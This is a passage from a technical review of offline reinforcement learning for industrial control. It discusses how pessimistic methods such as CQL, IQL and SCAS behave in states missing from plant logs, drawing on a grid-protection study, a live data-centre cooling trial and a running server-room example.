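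$$\text{policy error} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\left[\big(\pi(s) - \pi^*(s)\big)^2\right]$$

They calculated this error for three sources of states $\rho$: the training data, held-out records from the same data set, and the states the controller reached when it ran. They trained IQL controllers offline on six simulated robot tasks, then let them keep learning through live interaction.

In many of the tasks, live learning reduced only the error in states the controller reached for itself, while the errors on training and held-out data often did not change. The error in states the controller reached was also the best predictor of performance. Park and colleagues conclude that current methods may already learn nearly the best possible policy for logged states, and that performance often depends on what the policy does in other states. For a plant operator, then, a good score on held-out log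 records is weak evidence of how the controller will behave in service.

The evidence comes from one algorithm in simulation. The states a controller reaches also change as it learns, so part of the improvement could come from visiting easier states rather than choosing better actions in difficult ones. The controllers' own actions led to these states, whereas a heat wave or a new customer's servers would affect a plant from outside.

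Park and colleagues also varied the noise in an expert's actions to produce data sets with different coverage. Controllers generally improved as the data covered more states, even though the logged actions became worse. This agrees with the building simulations of Wang and colleagues, where the best logs contained some poor decisions.

How the policy was derived from the Q-values also mattered, often more than how the Q-values were learned. IQL's weighted imitation keeps the policy's actions within the convex hull of the logged ones. Training the policy to choose actions with high Q-values, with a penalty for departing from the logged actions, allows some extrapolation. This approach, which is similar to TD3+BC, matched or beat weighted imitation in 15 of 16 comparisons.

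Park and colleagues also tried adjusting each action in service:

$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\, \nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

The adjustment moves the action in the direction that raises its Q-value fastest, while the Q-network stays fixed and $\beta$ controls the size of the move. It improved IQL on many of eight tasks, which suggests that a Q-network often contains useful information the policy has not learned. At 800 kW in the server room, however, the estimated Q-values are higher for slower fans, so the adjustment would slow the fans and make the overheating worse.

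### Familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations

Unvisited states can also be new combinations of familiar conditions. Duan, He and colleagues (2025) studied this in a driving simulator in *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*. The controller drove a car through a roundabout with four other vehicles, which were either all cars or all bicycles in training but a mixture in testing. Cars and bicycles differ in size, acceleration and top speed, so mixed traffic behaves differently from either kind of training traffic.

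Duan and colleagues compared CQL's Q-values in mixed traffic with the rewards the car went on to collect, in both successful and failed runs. CQL assigned similar Q-values to mixed and familiar traffic, which they interpret as a sign of memorisation. This is direct evidence that Q-values can stay high in unvisited states, because CQL's penalty did not make them noticeably lower there than in familiar traffic. The comparison is a graph for one environment, so it supports the general pattern better than any particular size of error.

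They argue that more data of the same kind would not help. The training simulator never generated mixed traffic, so neither further exploration nor more recorded runs could include it. The server room has the same problem, since another year of logs at 400 to 600 kW would still contain no records at 800 kW.

One controller imitated successful runs using a diffusion model, a network that generates a plan by gradually removing noise. It also received each vehicle's type as an input. In mixed traffic, it crashed about half as often as the methods it was compared with, including CQL.

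Methods without pessimism can also fail in new combinations. Duan and colleagues also tested MAPPO, an algorithm that learns by live interaction, on team battles in the game StarCraft II. After training on teams with only one type of unit, it did 55.2% worse with mixed teams of five and 33.3% worse with mixed teams of three. The driving comparison did not include the same Q-learning algorithm without CQL's penalty, so we can't tell from it whether the penalty made the Q-values in mixed traffic more or less accurate.

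### A grid controller that trips without a fault

Protective relays monitor voltage and current on power lines and open circuit breakers when a fault such as a short circuit occurs. They must disconnect the faulty line within milliseconds but ignore harmless disturbances such as those from routine switching. Oelhaf, Luce and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Distribution-Grid Protection*, trained a CQL controller to do this in a simulated distribution network with 15 line segments.

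The data were 4,507 half-second recordings, sampled 9,600 times per second. Of these, 4,353 contained a fault and 154 a harmless event. Oelhaf and colleagues set aside 214 fault recordings and 11 harmless ones for testing, which left 4,139 and 143 for development. At every sample, the controller either waited or tripped one of the 15 lines, based on the last 48 samples of 174 voltage and current channels and 348 features derived from them.

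The controller received a reward of 5 for tripping the correct line after a fault or for waiting after a harmless event. It received 0 for waiting before an event or during a fault, and −100 for tripping the wrong line or tripping when there was no fault.

The recordings were fixed, so a trip did not change the electrical signals that followed. Oelhaf and colleagues added examples of wrong-line trips during faults, but the training archive contained no trips before an event or in a non-fault episode. It therefore had no examples of the −100 reward for an unnecessary trip.

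Each test episode was judged by the controller's first trip, because later decisions cannot undo that trip. The default controller used a CQL weight ($\alpha$ in the earlier formulas) of 0.5.

| CQL weight | Correct line first (of 214 faults) | Wrong line first | No trip during a fault | Tripped without a fault (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 1 | 13 | 4 |
| 0.5 (default) | 210 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
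| 0.9 | 197 | 15 | 2 | 6 |

The default controller chose the correct line first in 98.13% of the fault episodes, including all 193 conventional short circuits. Its median delay was one sample, or about 0.1 milliseconds. But it also tripped a line in 8 of the 11 non-fault episodes (73%). Each time, tripping had a higher Q-value than waiting, and the controller had no way to report that the event was unfamiliar.

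Scoring each sample separately hid the problem because it gave a false-positive rate of only 2.05%, even though a single false positive is enough to disconnect customers. The controller never tripped before a fault began, so all the false positives came from the 11 non-fault episodes, where they made up roughly 8% of the samples.

Oelhaf and colleagues also changed the penalty for unnecessary trips from −100 to −10 and then to −200. All three settings produced identical predictions because the archive contained no examples the penalty could apply to. Raising the penalty would therefore not have made the controller more cautious.

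CQL is supposed to compensate for missing examples of bad actions. In the archive's non-fault states, where the logged action was to wait, CQL's loss lowers the value of tripping relative to waiting. But those states came from only 143 recordings. A plausible explanation for the failures is that the network could not distinguish some new disturbances from faults, and so assigned tripping the high value it has during a fault.

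Changing the CQL weight had no consistent effect. A weight of 0.1 gave the fewest unnecessary trips, but the controller also missed 13 faults, which Oelhaf and colleagues interpret as a lower tendency to trip at all. A weight of 0.9 gave fewer unnecessary trips than the default but led to 15 wrong-line trips. This may be because CQL's third term raises the value of every action in the archive, which included the added wrong-line trips.

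After seeing the first results, they also tried raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.99. Unnecessary trips fell from 8 to 6, and correct first trips rose from 210 to 211. In their formulation, a trip ends the episode while waiting leads to further rewards, so a higher discount factor can favour waiting.

The small number of non-fault episodes limits these comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of unnecessary trips is 43 to 90% at the default weight and 15 to 65% at a weight of 0.1, so the difference may be due to chance. Oelhaf and colleagues trained each version from only one random starting point. They did not run a version without CQL, so the study cannot show whether pessimism increased or reduced the unnecessary trips.

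The training data included other harmless disturbances on the same network, so the non-fault test episodes were also not entirely new to the controller, and the study tests thinly covered states. It shows that a CQL controller that is accurate where its data are plentiful can still act decisively and wrongly where they are sparse.

### Whether pessimism makes unvisited states rarer

One argument for pessimism is that it keeps a controller out of unfamiliar states. At 500 kW, a fan speed of 40% would warm the air to 29°C, a temperature missing from the log. A pessimistic controller that stays at 70% keeps the air at 23°C. The survival instinct described earlier is a formal version of this effect. The benefit could be large, because Park and colleagues found that performance depended heavily on how well controllers acted in the states they themselves reached.

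The protection is incomplete even for states the controller causes, since Zhou and colleagues found that MOPO's controllers still reached unfamiliar states outside the learned model. It does not apply to outside events, such as an 800 kW load that arrives whatever the fan speed. Familiar actions can then take the plant further from its log. Running the fans at 70% would let the air warm to 27.8°C, a temperature the log does not contain, while the untried full speed would hold it at 24.0°C. Methods that steer a plant back towards logged states are designed to use this difference.

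*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* reports that learned cooling control has deteriorated under changing conditions in real data centres, and that simplified assumptions about load inflate results in simulation. The finding concerns learned cooling control in general, so it does not show how much pessimism would have helped.

### Whether more pessimism means worse generalisation

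Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue in *Generalization in offline RL* that the pattern of pessimism matters more than its amount. Some other researchers recommend keeping pessimism as mild as possible so that a controller can generalise.

Weltevrede and colleagues used a simulated two-joint arm that must move its hand to the centre of a circle. In training, the arm's shoulder was at one of four evenly spaced points on the circle, and in testing it could be anywhere on the circle. Rotating the whole arrangement does not change the correct action. They trained networks to reproduce Q-values they had deliberately lowered, either in the same way at all four positions or in a pattern that broke the symmetry. The best possible return was about 1.

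| Largest reduction in a Q-value | Test return, same pattern at every position | Test return, pattern that breaks the symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

Strong pessimism did no harm when it was symmetric. With the asymmetric pattern, performance fell as pessimism increased, and was poor even at the training positions under the largest reduction. Weltevrede and colleagues also prove that symmetric pessimism of any strength can allow perfect generalisation. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and a large enough gap between the values of the best and next-best actions.

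In offline learning, the controller's behavior in a state missing from the log depends on what the log does contain. When Weltevrede and colleagues trained IQL on data from a single shoulder position, its test return was 0.49 with expert data and 0.32 with poor data. Adding a loss that penalized different outputs for rotated copies of the same state raised the returns to 0.98 and 0.85.

Plant logs often cover some actions much better than others. Suppose a room has two identical cooling units, and its log contains many fan speeds for the first unit but only one speed, 80%, for the second. Pessimism will discourage changes to the second fan's speed, although they would have the same effect as changes to the first. If the heat load then rises beside the second unit, the controller may adjust the first unit's fan instead.

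The result does not extend to a load of 800 kW, because no symmetry in the log links that load to 500 kW. Rotating the arm leaves the correct action unchanged, but raising the load from 500 to 800 kW raises the correct fan speed from 70% to at least 90%.

### Whether networks fall back on cautious outputs

A further argument is that neural networks may become cautious on their own when their inputs are unfamiliar. The common view is the opposite, and *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes networks as known to make overconfident predictions for state-action pairs outside their data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions often drift towards a constant as the inputs become less familiar. The constant is close to the best single prediction for a network that cannot see its input:

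$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct output for training example $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. With a squared loss, the constant is the average of the training outputs. Kang and colleagues observed the drift on eight image and text data sets, with three loss functions and several types of network. They propose that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed bias terms dominate the output.

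Whether drifting towards a constant prediction makes a controller cautious depends on the constant. Kang and colleagues tested networks that could either name the subject of a picture or abstain. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. With ten possible subjects, naming one without looking earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average. As the pictures became noisier, the outputs of a network trained to predict these rewards drifted towards −3.5 for every subject and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more often. An ordinary classifier, trained only to name the correct subject, almost never abstained.

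In the server room, a controller that fell back on the constants would overheat the servers at 800 kW. The average Q-value in the log is about 100 for 70% speed and 99.9 for 80%, so a Q-network would choose 70%. An imitating actor would choose the average logged speed of 77%, which is also too slow.

A learned plant model would be falsely reassuring. If the logged loads are spread evenly between 400 and 600 kW, the average air temperature in the log is 22.3°C, with a standard deviation of about 1.0°C. A model that defaulted to these figures at unfamiliar loads would predict 22.3°C at 800 kW. The true temperature at 70% speed is 27.8°C, so the error of 5.5°C is more than five times the predicted spread. That spread would probably still be wider than at familiar loads, which could warn operators who monitored it. If every network in an ensemble drifted to the same constant, their disagreement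 would shrink at unfamiliar loads, where operators would need it as a warning.

It is also unclear whether a plant's networks would behave like those in the experiments. Kang and colleagues studied inputs with many dimensions, found exceptions such as images deliberately altered to mislead a network, and left Q-learning for future work. A reading of 800 kW among 80 otherwise normal measurements is unfamiliar in a different way from a noisy photograph. A network with only a few inputs may instead extrapolate in a straight line, as in the earlier examples.

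The drift produces caution only if the safest action has the best average reward in the log. Suppose the server room's log also included full speed, always with a reward of 0.7, and that overheating occurred in 5% of the records at 70% speed and 5% of those at 80%. The average reward would be 0.95 × 1.0 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05 at 70% and 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.145 at 80%, so a network that fell back on average rewards would choose full speed. The log must therefore contain both the safe action and the failures that make it preferable, but operators of a well-run plant try to prevent those failures.

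## Methods that prepare a controller for states outside the logs

At 800 kW, full fan speed would keep the server room below its temperature limit, but none of the pessimistic controllers described so far would choose it. *Back to the Manifold* (2022), which proposes a recovery method for robots, argues that offline reinforcement learning has no mechanism for recovering from an unfamiliar starting state or an outside disturbance. Researchers have tried two ways to provide one. State correction trains the policy to steer the plant back to logged conditions. The other approach builds physical structure into the networks so that what they learn from logged states carries over to new ones. A group at Tsinghua University has tested the second approach in a working data centre.

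### Steering back to familiar states

State correction creates unfamiliar states by adding a little random noise to a logged state $s$, which gives an altered state $\hat s$. A learned plant model $M$ then predicts the state that the policy's action would lead to from $\hat s$, and training adjusts the policy until this prediction resembles the state that followed $s$ in the log.

Suppose the air in the server room moves halfway towards its final temperature at each step. In one record, the load is 500 kW, the fans run at 70%, and the air stays at 23.0°C. If the noise raises the temperature to 23.2°C, a fan speed of about 72% would bring the air back to 23.0°C in one step, so training moves the policy towards 72% in the altered state. A behaviour constraint would discourage 72% because the log doesn't contain that speed, whereas state correction evaluates actions by the states they lead to.

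The first method of this kind, state deviation correction (SDC, 2022), trains a second model $N$ of which states follow which in the log, whatever the action. As Mao and colleagues describe it, SDC then adds the following term to the policy's training:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat s}\Big[\mathrm{MMD}\big(M(\cdot \mid \hat s, \pi(\hat s)),\, N(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

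BEAR uses MMD to compare two groups of sampled actions, whereas here it compares next states. OSR (2023), which Jiang, Yao and Tan also developed, uses an inverse model to estimate the action that would take the plant from the altered state to the state it should reach. OSR then trains the policy to match that action.

Neither method prevents extrapolation error, so both add a CQL penalty. Both also treat every logged state as an equally good destination, so if the log includes hours when the servers were too hot, the controller learns to return to those conditions too. Jiang and colleagues object that nobody has shown that returning to logged states is the best response, and they suggest also rewarding the outcome of the next step.

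SCAS (2024), the method of Mao and colleagues, steers towards the better logged states. It replaces $N$ with a version that favours next states of high value $V$:

$$N^*(s' \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\, e^{\,b\,V(s')}\, N(s' \mid s)$$

$Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a larger $b$ favours high values more strongly. In practice, SCAS doesn't need to train $N$ or $N^*$. It takes pairs of consecutive states from the log and weights each pair by how much the value rose between them. The policy maximises

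$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,\pi(s))\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat s}\Big[e^{\,b\,(V(s')-V(s))}\,\big\lVert M(\hat s,\pi(\hat s)) - s' \big\rVert^2\Big]$$

The first part favours actions with high Q-values. The second penalises the distance between the predicted next state and the logged one. Mao and colleagues set $b$ to 5 and $\lambda$ to 0.25, and cap the weights at 50. With these settings, a step that raised the value by 0.1 gets a weight of 1.65, and one that lowered it by 0.5 gets 0.08.

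SCAS can only choose among next states in the log. In the middle of the six-hour cooling failure described earlier, every logged next state is hot, so the weighting cannot direct the controller to a better one.

Mao and colleagues prove that the second part also discourages untried actions. If the plant is deterministic and the noise is zero, the policy that best satisfies it has probabilities proportional to $\pi_\beta(a \mid s)\,e^{\,b\,V(s')}$, where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. An action never logged in state $s$ therefore has zero probability. The proof assumes a table of states and a model that gives unlogged transitions zero probability. A neural network might wrongly predict that an untried fan speed of 40% leads to a familiar temperature, and the penalty would then allow that speed.

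### How SCAS performed in simulation

The Q-values in the robot experiments support the claim about untried actions. When Mao and colleagues removed the CQL penalty from SDC and OSR, the Q-values of both methods diverged early in training. The Q-values of SCAS stayed close to the returns its policy earned over 1,000 simulated episodes.

To compare the states that different controllers visit, they also trained SCAS, CQL and TD3+BC on moderately skilled and expert data from the running robot. They collected 50,000 states from each controller and plotted them with 50,000 states from the data. CQL and TD3+BC often reached states outside the region the data covered, and those states had extremely low values. SCAS stayed almost entirely inside that region and largely avoided its low-value parts. The comparison covers one data set, and the plotting method, t-SNE, reduces many measurements to two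 dimensions without preserving distances. Still, it is direct evidence that a controller trained to avoid untried actions can end up in states absent from the data.

The table gives total D4RL scores.

| Data sets | Imitation | TD3+BC | CQL | IQL | OSR | SDC | SCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, hopping and running robots (12 sets) | 472.7 | 698.5 | 708.9 | 718.8 | 606.7 | 714.6 | 810.1 |
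| Four-legged robot in a maze (6 sets) | 123.6 | 120.2 | 218.0 | 392.4 | 185.2 | 289.2 | 410.8 |

SCAS scores 91 points higher than IQL on the first group, but about 85 of those points come from the four hopping-robot data sets. A hopping robot falls easily, and a fall ends the episode, so recovering from small deviations helps it more than it helps the other robots. A cooling plant that runs well below its temperature limit may gain less from SCAS.

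Mao and colleagues used the same settings for every data set, which matters to an operator who can't tune them on a live plant. The settings also worked on NeoRL, a collection whose data, like plant logs, come from more cautious controllers and so cover less. SCAS scored a total of 548.7 on NeoRL, compared with 504.6 for CQL and 546.5 for MOBILE, both of which were tuned for each data set.

The robustness test added random noise to the actions during some steps of each test episode but left the robots' mechanics unchanged. The noise had a magnitude of 0.5, where actions usually range from −1 to 1. In a plant, this would resemble a valve that does not quite follow its commands. SCAS scored higher than TD3+BC, CQL and SDC at every level of disturbance, and its score fell less as the disturbance grew.

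### Tests with whole regions missing

In a more demanding experiment, Mao and colleagues simulated a point robot that moves around a rectangular area, deleted all data from one quarter of the area, and started every test there. SCAS left that quarter after 22.8 steps on average and scored 571.9, while IQL took 37.7 steps and scored 335.0.

The noise was far too small to move a logged state deep into the deleted region, so the policy cannot have learned from it how to act there. The policy must have extrapolated from what it learned near the edge. Extrapolation was relatively safe because the robot moves the same way everywhere on the map. It would be less safe in the server room, where the effect of a given fan speed changes with the load.

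In *Diffusion Policies for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ada, Oztop and Ugur (2023) trained a policy network to reconstruct its input state as well as choose an action, so that it would learn features useful in new states. They removed several regions from a navigation data set, including the one around the goal, and report a 167% improvement over a competing method. *RAD* retrieves good target states from the data and plans towards them. It outperformed the methods it was compared with in tests that started from states typical of random behaviour rather than those in its training data.

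*DiSA-IQL* (2025) tested a soft robot arm on 500 targets, some in a region missing from the training data. CQL did worst of the four methods, with a success rate of 33.2% and a negative average reward. But CQL's movements were already unstable on familiar targets, so poor generalisation does not fully explain its low score.

*CDSA* (2024) uses a network that estimates the direction in which the data become denser, instead of using random noise. An inverse model converts that direction into a correction to the action. The method can correct actions in any state the plant reaches, but the estimated direction is least reliable far from the data, where the controller most needs correction.

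### Why small noise does not represent a new load or a failed pump

SCAS rescales each measurement to a standard deviation of 1 and uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.003. If the server room's logged loads are spread evenly from 400 to 600 kW, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.17 kW. The 200 kW gap between the highest logged load and 800 kW is more than 1,000 times as large.

Mao and colleagues tested several noise levels on four maze data sets and got the best results at 0.001 or 0.01. At a level of 1, performance fell sharply on all four because the altered states no longer gave useful training signals. Even that level would add only about 58 kW to a typical load, so a simulated load of 800 kW would remain very rare.

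Suppose engineers raised the load in some records to 800 kW instead of adding random noise. No fan speed can lower the load, so the policy could only try to restore the temperature. If the logged temperature was 23°C, full fan speed would come closest, with the air settling at 24.0°C. State correction would then teach the controller to choose full speed, the one action that the other methods avoid.

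However, this requires a plant model that is accurate at a load and a fan speed that are both missing from the log. If the model predicts the average logged temperature of 22.3°C at unfamiliar loads, as the findings of Kang and colleagues suggest it might, its prediction will be the same for every fan speed and the correction term will have no effect on the policy. Mao and colleagues found that SCAS performed better as its plant model became more accurate, but they measured that accuracy on the training data.

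Noise also does not reproduce how the readings change in a new operating regime. It changes each of the 80 measurements independently, while a jump in server load changes dozens of them together. Training on noisy states may therefore teach a controller to ignore one faulty sensor without preparing it for a real change that affects many of them at once.

A failed pump is even harder to prepare for because it changes what the controller's actions do. With no chilled water flowing, faster fans only circulate warm air. The plant model, trained on a log in which the pump worked, will still predict cooling from faster fans, however much noise engineers add to the readings. They would need records of similar failures or a physical model of the plant without the pump.

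State correction can still help when a controller's own small errors lead it into unfamiliar states, but it has had little testing on plants. SCAS is designed for continuous settings such as fan speeds. Mao and colleagues note that discrete settings, such as the switches in a power grid, would need a different way of altering states.

*Beyond Penalization* (2026) penalises unfamiliar actions during training only if they seem likely to do harm. It trains diffusion models on the logged states and actions, and treats a new example as unfamiliar if the models reconstruct it poorly. A learned plant model then separates the unfamiliar actions that seem likely to help from those that seem likely to harm. The paper lists as a limitation that the method depends on the accuracy of both the diffusion models and the plant model. In the server room, a plant model that failed to predict overheating at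 40% fan speed would classify that harmful setting as promising.

### Forward and backward predictions that agree

The second approach starts from the physics of the plant. Cheng, Zhan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Look Beneath the Surface* that strict pessimism suits small logs poorly, because almost everything then counts as unfamiliar. They look for a property of the plant that holds everywhere and that a network can learn from few records.

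Cheng and colleagues chose the property of time-reversal symmetry. The basic laws of mechanics work equally well if time runs backwards, so a film of two colliding billiard balls looks plausible in either direction. Real plants break this symmetry because friction only slows things down and heat flows only from hot to cold. The researchers therefore use a weaker requirement. They train one network to predict the change from the current state to the next, and another to predict the reverse change from the next state and the action just taken. The two predictions should add up to zero.

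Suppose the air cools from 24.0°C to 23.5°C in one step at 80% fan speed. The forward network should predict a change of −0.5°C from 24.0°C, and the reverse network a change of +0.5°C from 23.5°C. If the reverse network predicts +0.3°C instead, the two predictions differ in magnitude by 0.2°C, and training reduces the square of that difference.

The networks work on a compressed description of the plant, which an encoder $\phi$ produces. It converts a state into a list of numbers $z_s$ and an action into another list, $z_a$. With a forward network $f$ and a reverse network $g$, the consistency loss is

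$$\ell_{\text{sym}}(z_s, z_a) = \big\lVert f(z_s,z_a) + g\big(z_s + f(z_s,z_a),\, z_a\big) \big\rVert^2$$

During training, the loss helps keep the networks from memorising chance patterns in a small log. After training, Cheng and colleagues use it to judge whether an untried action is trustworthy, since a large inconsistency suggests that the networks predict the action's effect poorly. Their controllers can therefore choose some untried actions that an ordinary constraint would exclude. The researchers report that the method worked well on robot data sets cut to 1% of their original size, where other methods did much worse.

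The forward and reverse networks can agree on a wrong answer, as the networks in an ensemble can. If neither has learned that a higher load warms the room, the forward network might predict −0.5 at 800 kW and the reverse network +0.5. The loss would be zero, although the real air would be getting warmer.

### The data-centre controller

Zhan and colleagues adapted this method to cool the two rooms in their trial, which host the servers of a large video-sharing website. Their encoder represents each room as a graph whose nodes are sensors (temperature and humidity) and air-cooling units (fan speeds and valve openings). Edges connect nearby sensors to each other and each unit to the sensors it affects. The network therefore doesn't have to learn from a narrow log which of the 10 or 11 units cools which aisle.

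A graph network applies the same calculation at every node of a given kind, so data from a unit whose fan speed varied can help it predict the effect of a similar unit whose fan speed never changed. This partly addresses the earlier problem of the room with two identical units and uneven logs.

The policy objective is that of TD3+BC with the consistency loss as an extra term:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\lambda\, Q\big(\phi(s,\pi(s))\big) - \big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2 - \ell_{\text{sym}}\big(\phi(s,\pi(s))\big)\Big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\text{average of } |Q|}$$

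The Q-network receives the encoder's output instead of the raw readings. The method keeps the squared penalty, so the live controller remains pessimistic about untried actions. Zhan and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 2.5 to 10 and found that raising $\alpha$ could save more energy, up to a point.

Their constraint was looser than those values suggest because they rescaled fan speeds to run from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1. This makes every squared distance a quarter as large, so their range of $\alpha$ corresponds to 10 to 40 on the robot scale. In the invented server room, without the consistency term, an $\alpha$ of 10 on their scale would lower the fan speed to 72%, compared with 76.7% at the default robot setting.

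The logs held about 180,000 records for Room A and 140,000 for Room B, each with more than 100 state and action measurements. Robot benchmarks often have a million records for much simpler tasks. The plant's logs also had little variety, because the PID loops controlled the cooling units as a group and the operators rarely changed the temperature targets.

### More than 2,000 hours of live operation

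The trial ran between January and December 2024. The operator first let the controller run four units in each room, then six, and finally all of them. During the early stages, PID loops ran the other units and could have compensated for a poor decision. *LC-Opt* (2025) proposes a similar progression for liquid-cooled data centres, starting with a small test plant and moving to supervised control of non-critical equipment.

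Zhan and colleagues also smoothed the commands. Every five minutes, each cooling unit received the average of the policy's latest output and the four before it. If the policy switched from 70% to full speed, the fans would run at 76%, 82%, 88% and 94% before reaching 100% after 20 minutes. This protects the plant from a single erratic output but also delays the response to a real emergency.

The efficiency measure was the cooling units' energy use as a percentage of the servers' energy use, so a lower percentage is better.

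| Controller | Room A | Room B | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID, 5 and 6 May | 4.42 and 4.32 | 6.03 and 6.04 | |
| Learned, 4 units, 7 to 9 May | 3.62 to 3.68 | 5.16 to 5.19 | 14 to 18% |
| Learned, 6 units, 23 to 29 September | 3.63 | 5.06 | 16% |
| Learned, all units, autumn | 3.40 | 4.85 | 20 to 21% |

The May results are the most convincing because they come from neighbouring days with similar server loads. The largest improvements come from comparing late October and November with a PID day in May, so the season could account for part of them. Zhan and colleagues also compared the hours before and after the controller took over all the units that autumn. Cooling energy fell relative to server energy in both rooms, but the paper shows this only in graphs.

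The 14 to 21% saving covers the air-cooling units in the rooms but not the chillers and towers that supply them with cold water. Room A's units drew about 24 kW under PID and 20 kW when the learned controller ran all of them. The servers drew about 580 kW, so the saving equals about 1% of their consumption.

The controller saved energy mainly by slowing the fans and opening the water valves a little further, which could shift some of the work to the chillers. Any such shift was probably small, because the incoming water temperature and the water pump speed stayed steady when the controller took over. But Zhan and colleagues did not report the chillers' energy use.

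In the longest comparison, the learned controller ran four units in Room B for 14 days from 17 June, and PID ran them for the next 14. The learned controller used less cooling energy at every server load, and its advantage grew with the load. It also kept the hot aisle near 30°C, while temperatures under PID clustered around 29°C and 31.5°C.

Zhan and colleagues observed no violations of the 25°C cold-aisle limit throughout the trial. The PID loops also stayed within the limit during the 14-day comparison, so the results show that the learned controller matched them on safety, but not that it was safer.

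### CQL on the test rig

The operator's restrictions ruled out testing less trusted algorithms in the live rooms, so Zhan and colleagues built a small test rig with 22 servers and one cooling unit. Every two minutes, the controller chose one value, the target temperature of the air entering the unit. The rig's log covered 61 days and about 43,000 records, with more varied loads and settings than the commercial logs. The team set a stricter limit of 22°C to make the task harder.

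Each method controlled the rig for six hours at each of three server loads, averaging 4.9, 7.4 and 8.0 kW. The comparison included PID, model predictive control (which plans ahead with a learned linear model), IQL, CQL, FISOR (a specialised safe method) and CCA (an ordinary actor-critic algorithm trained on the log without pessimism).

CQL and CCA used less energy (presumably than the other existing methods) but did badly at keeping the cold aisle below the limit. Zhan and colleagues report that their own controller was the most efficient at every load and never broke the limit. They show the results only as bar charts.

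CQL is conservative about unfamiliar actions, but a familiar target temperature can still be too warm for a 22°C limit. This may be why it failed in the same way as the method with no pessimism. Only the reward discourages heat, so if CQL's Q-values underestimated the heat penalty, staying close to the log would not have kept the room cool. Poor tuning is another possible explanation, since Zhan and colleagues don't state CQL's penalty weight.

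They also removed parts of their method to see which mattered. On Room B's historical data, both the graph and the consistency loss reduced the plant model's prediction errors, and the graph helped more the further ahead the model predicted. On the rig, controllers trained with the consistency loss used less energy at both low and high loads.

Each of these runs lasted only six hours, and results from such runs can vary. In another experiment, Zhan and colleagues increased the reward's penalty for warm air. At high load, the cooling unit used 26.9% as much energy as the servers with the original penalty, 27.5% with 5 times the penalty, and 26.1% with 10 times. A stricter penalty should not save energy, so differences of this size between methods may be due to chance.

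### Whether the trial tested unvisited states

Zhan and colleagues do not report how many of the states in the live trial were missing from the logs. The average server loads in their results, from about 549 to 620 kW, are close to the historical averages. They describe no cooling failure, extreme heat or large expansion of the servers during the trial. The controller probably encountered many new combinations of 80 readings, but there is little evidence that it encountered a new operating regime.

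The closest test was the sudden fall and recovery in one rack's load described earlier. The learned controller adjusted its unit more promptly than the PID loop did. The event affected only one of many racks, and similar events may well appear in 15 months of logs.

The absence of violations is also weak evidence about rare events. If violations occurred independently and at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one every 670 hours, or about 13 a year. This bound would apply only to conditions like those in the trial.

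The controller's design gives a reason to doubt that it would handle a load of 800 kW. Its graph describes how sensors and cooling units affect one another, but server power and the temperature of the incoming water enter through an ordinary network, and nothing in the structure encodes how the room behaves at higher loads. Those two inputs would change if a customer filled the empty racks or a chiller failed.

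Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their temperature limits are only penalties in the reward and may not ensure safety in special conditions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that, as a further safeguard, the chiller controller of Luo and colleagues returned control to the building's existing rules when it could find no safe action.

### Replications and related trials

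No independent group appears to have repeated the data-centre trial. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites the reported saving of 14 to 21% without testing it. It also notes that critics faulted an earlier claim of a 40% saving at Google for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. The Tsinghua study passed peer review but covers only one data centre. The company Global Data Solutions supported the live experiments, part-funded the research and employed four of the researchers. The team is now building a start-up around industrial control.

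Other controllers trained on plant data have also run on real equipment. Bloor and colleagues describe one that controlled acidity in open tanks of algae. It learned first from the records of a PID loop and then retrained every day on new data. Another, which controlled temperatures in an industrial distillation column, was trained on historical records with calibrated Q-learning and then kept learning on the live plant. Both could correct their mistakes after deployment, so their success is not evidence that a fixed policy would cope with unfamiliar states.

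Research on symmetry has also continued, mostly on robots. *Reflex* (2026) trains controllers to treat mirror-image situations alike and reports faster learning and better final performance, but its controllers learn by live interaction. In a server room with matching rows of cooling units on either side, mirror symmetry could let a controller apply what it learned about a hot spot on the left to one on the right, but it would not help with a load that is new to both sides.

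In industrial energy more broadly, offline training is still mostly at the planning stage. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) reports on a controller running in a research factory and lists offline reinforcement learning as future work, mainly because it would reduce the need for detailed simulators.

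## Choosing the degree of pessimism and testing before deployment

Every pessimistic method has a setting for the strength of its constraint or penalty, such as $\alpha$ in CQL or $\lambda$ in MOPO. Researchers usually try several values in a simulator and report the best, and Wang and colleagues chose among their building controllers this way. An operator with only a log must choose before running any of the controllers on the plant. Off-policy evaluation is meant to make this possible by estimating from logs how a new policy would perform. But it is least reliable for actions and states missing from the log, which are the ones pessimism is supposed to guard against.

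### Why the highest estimate favours too little pessimism

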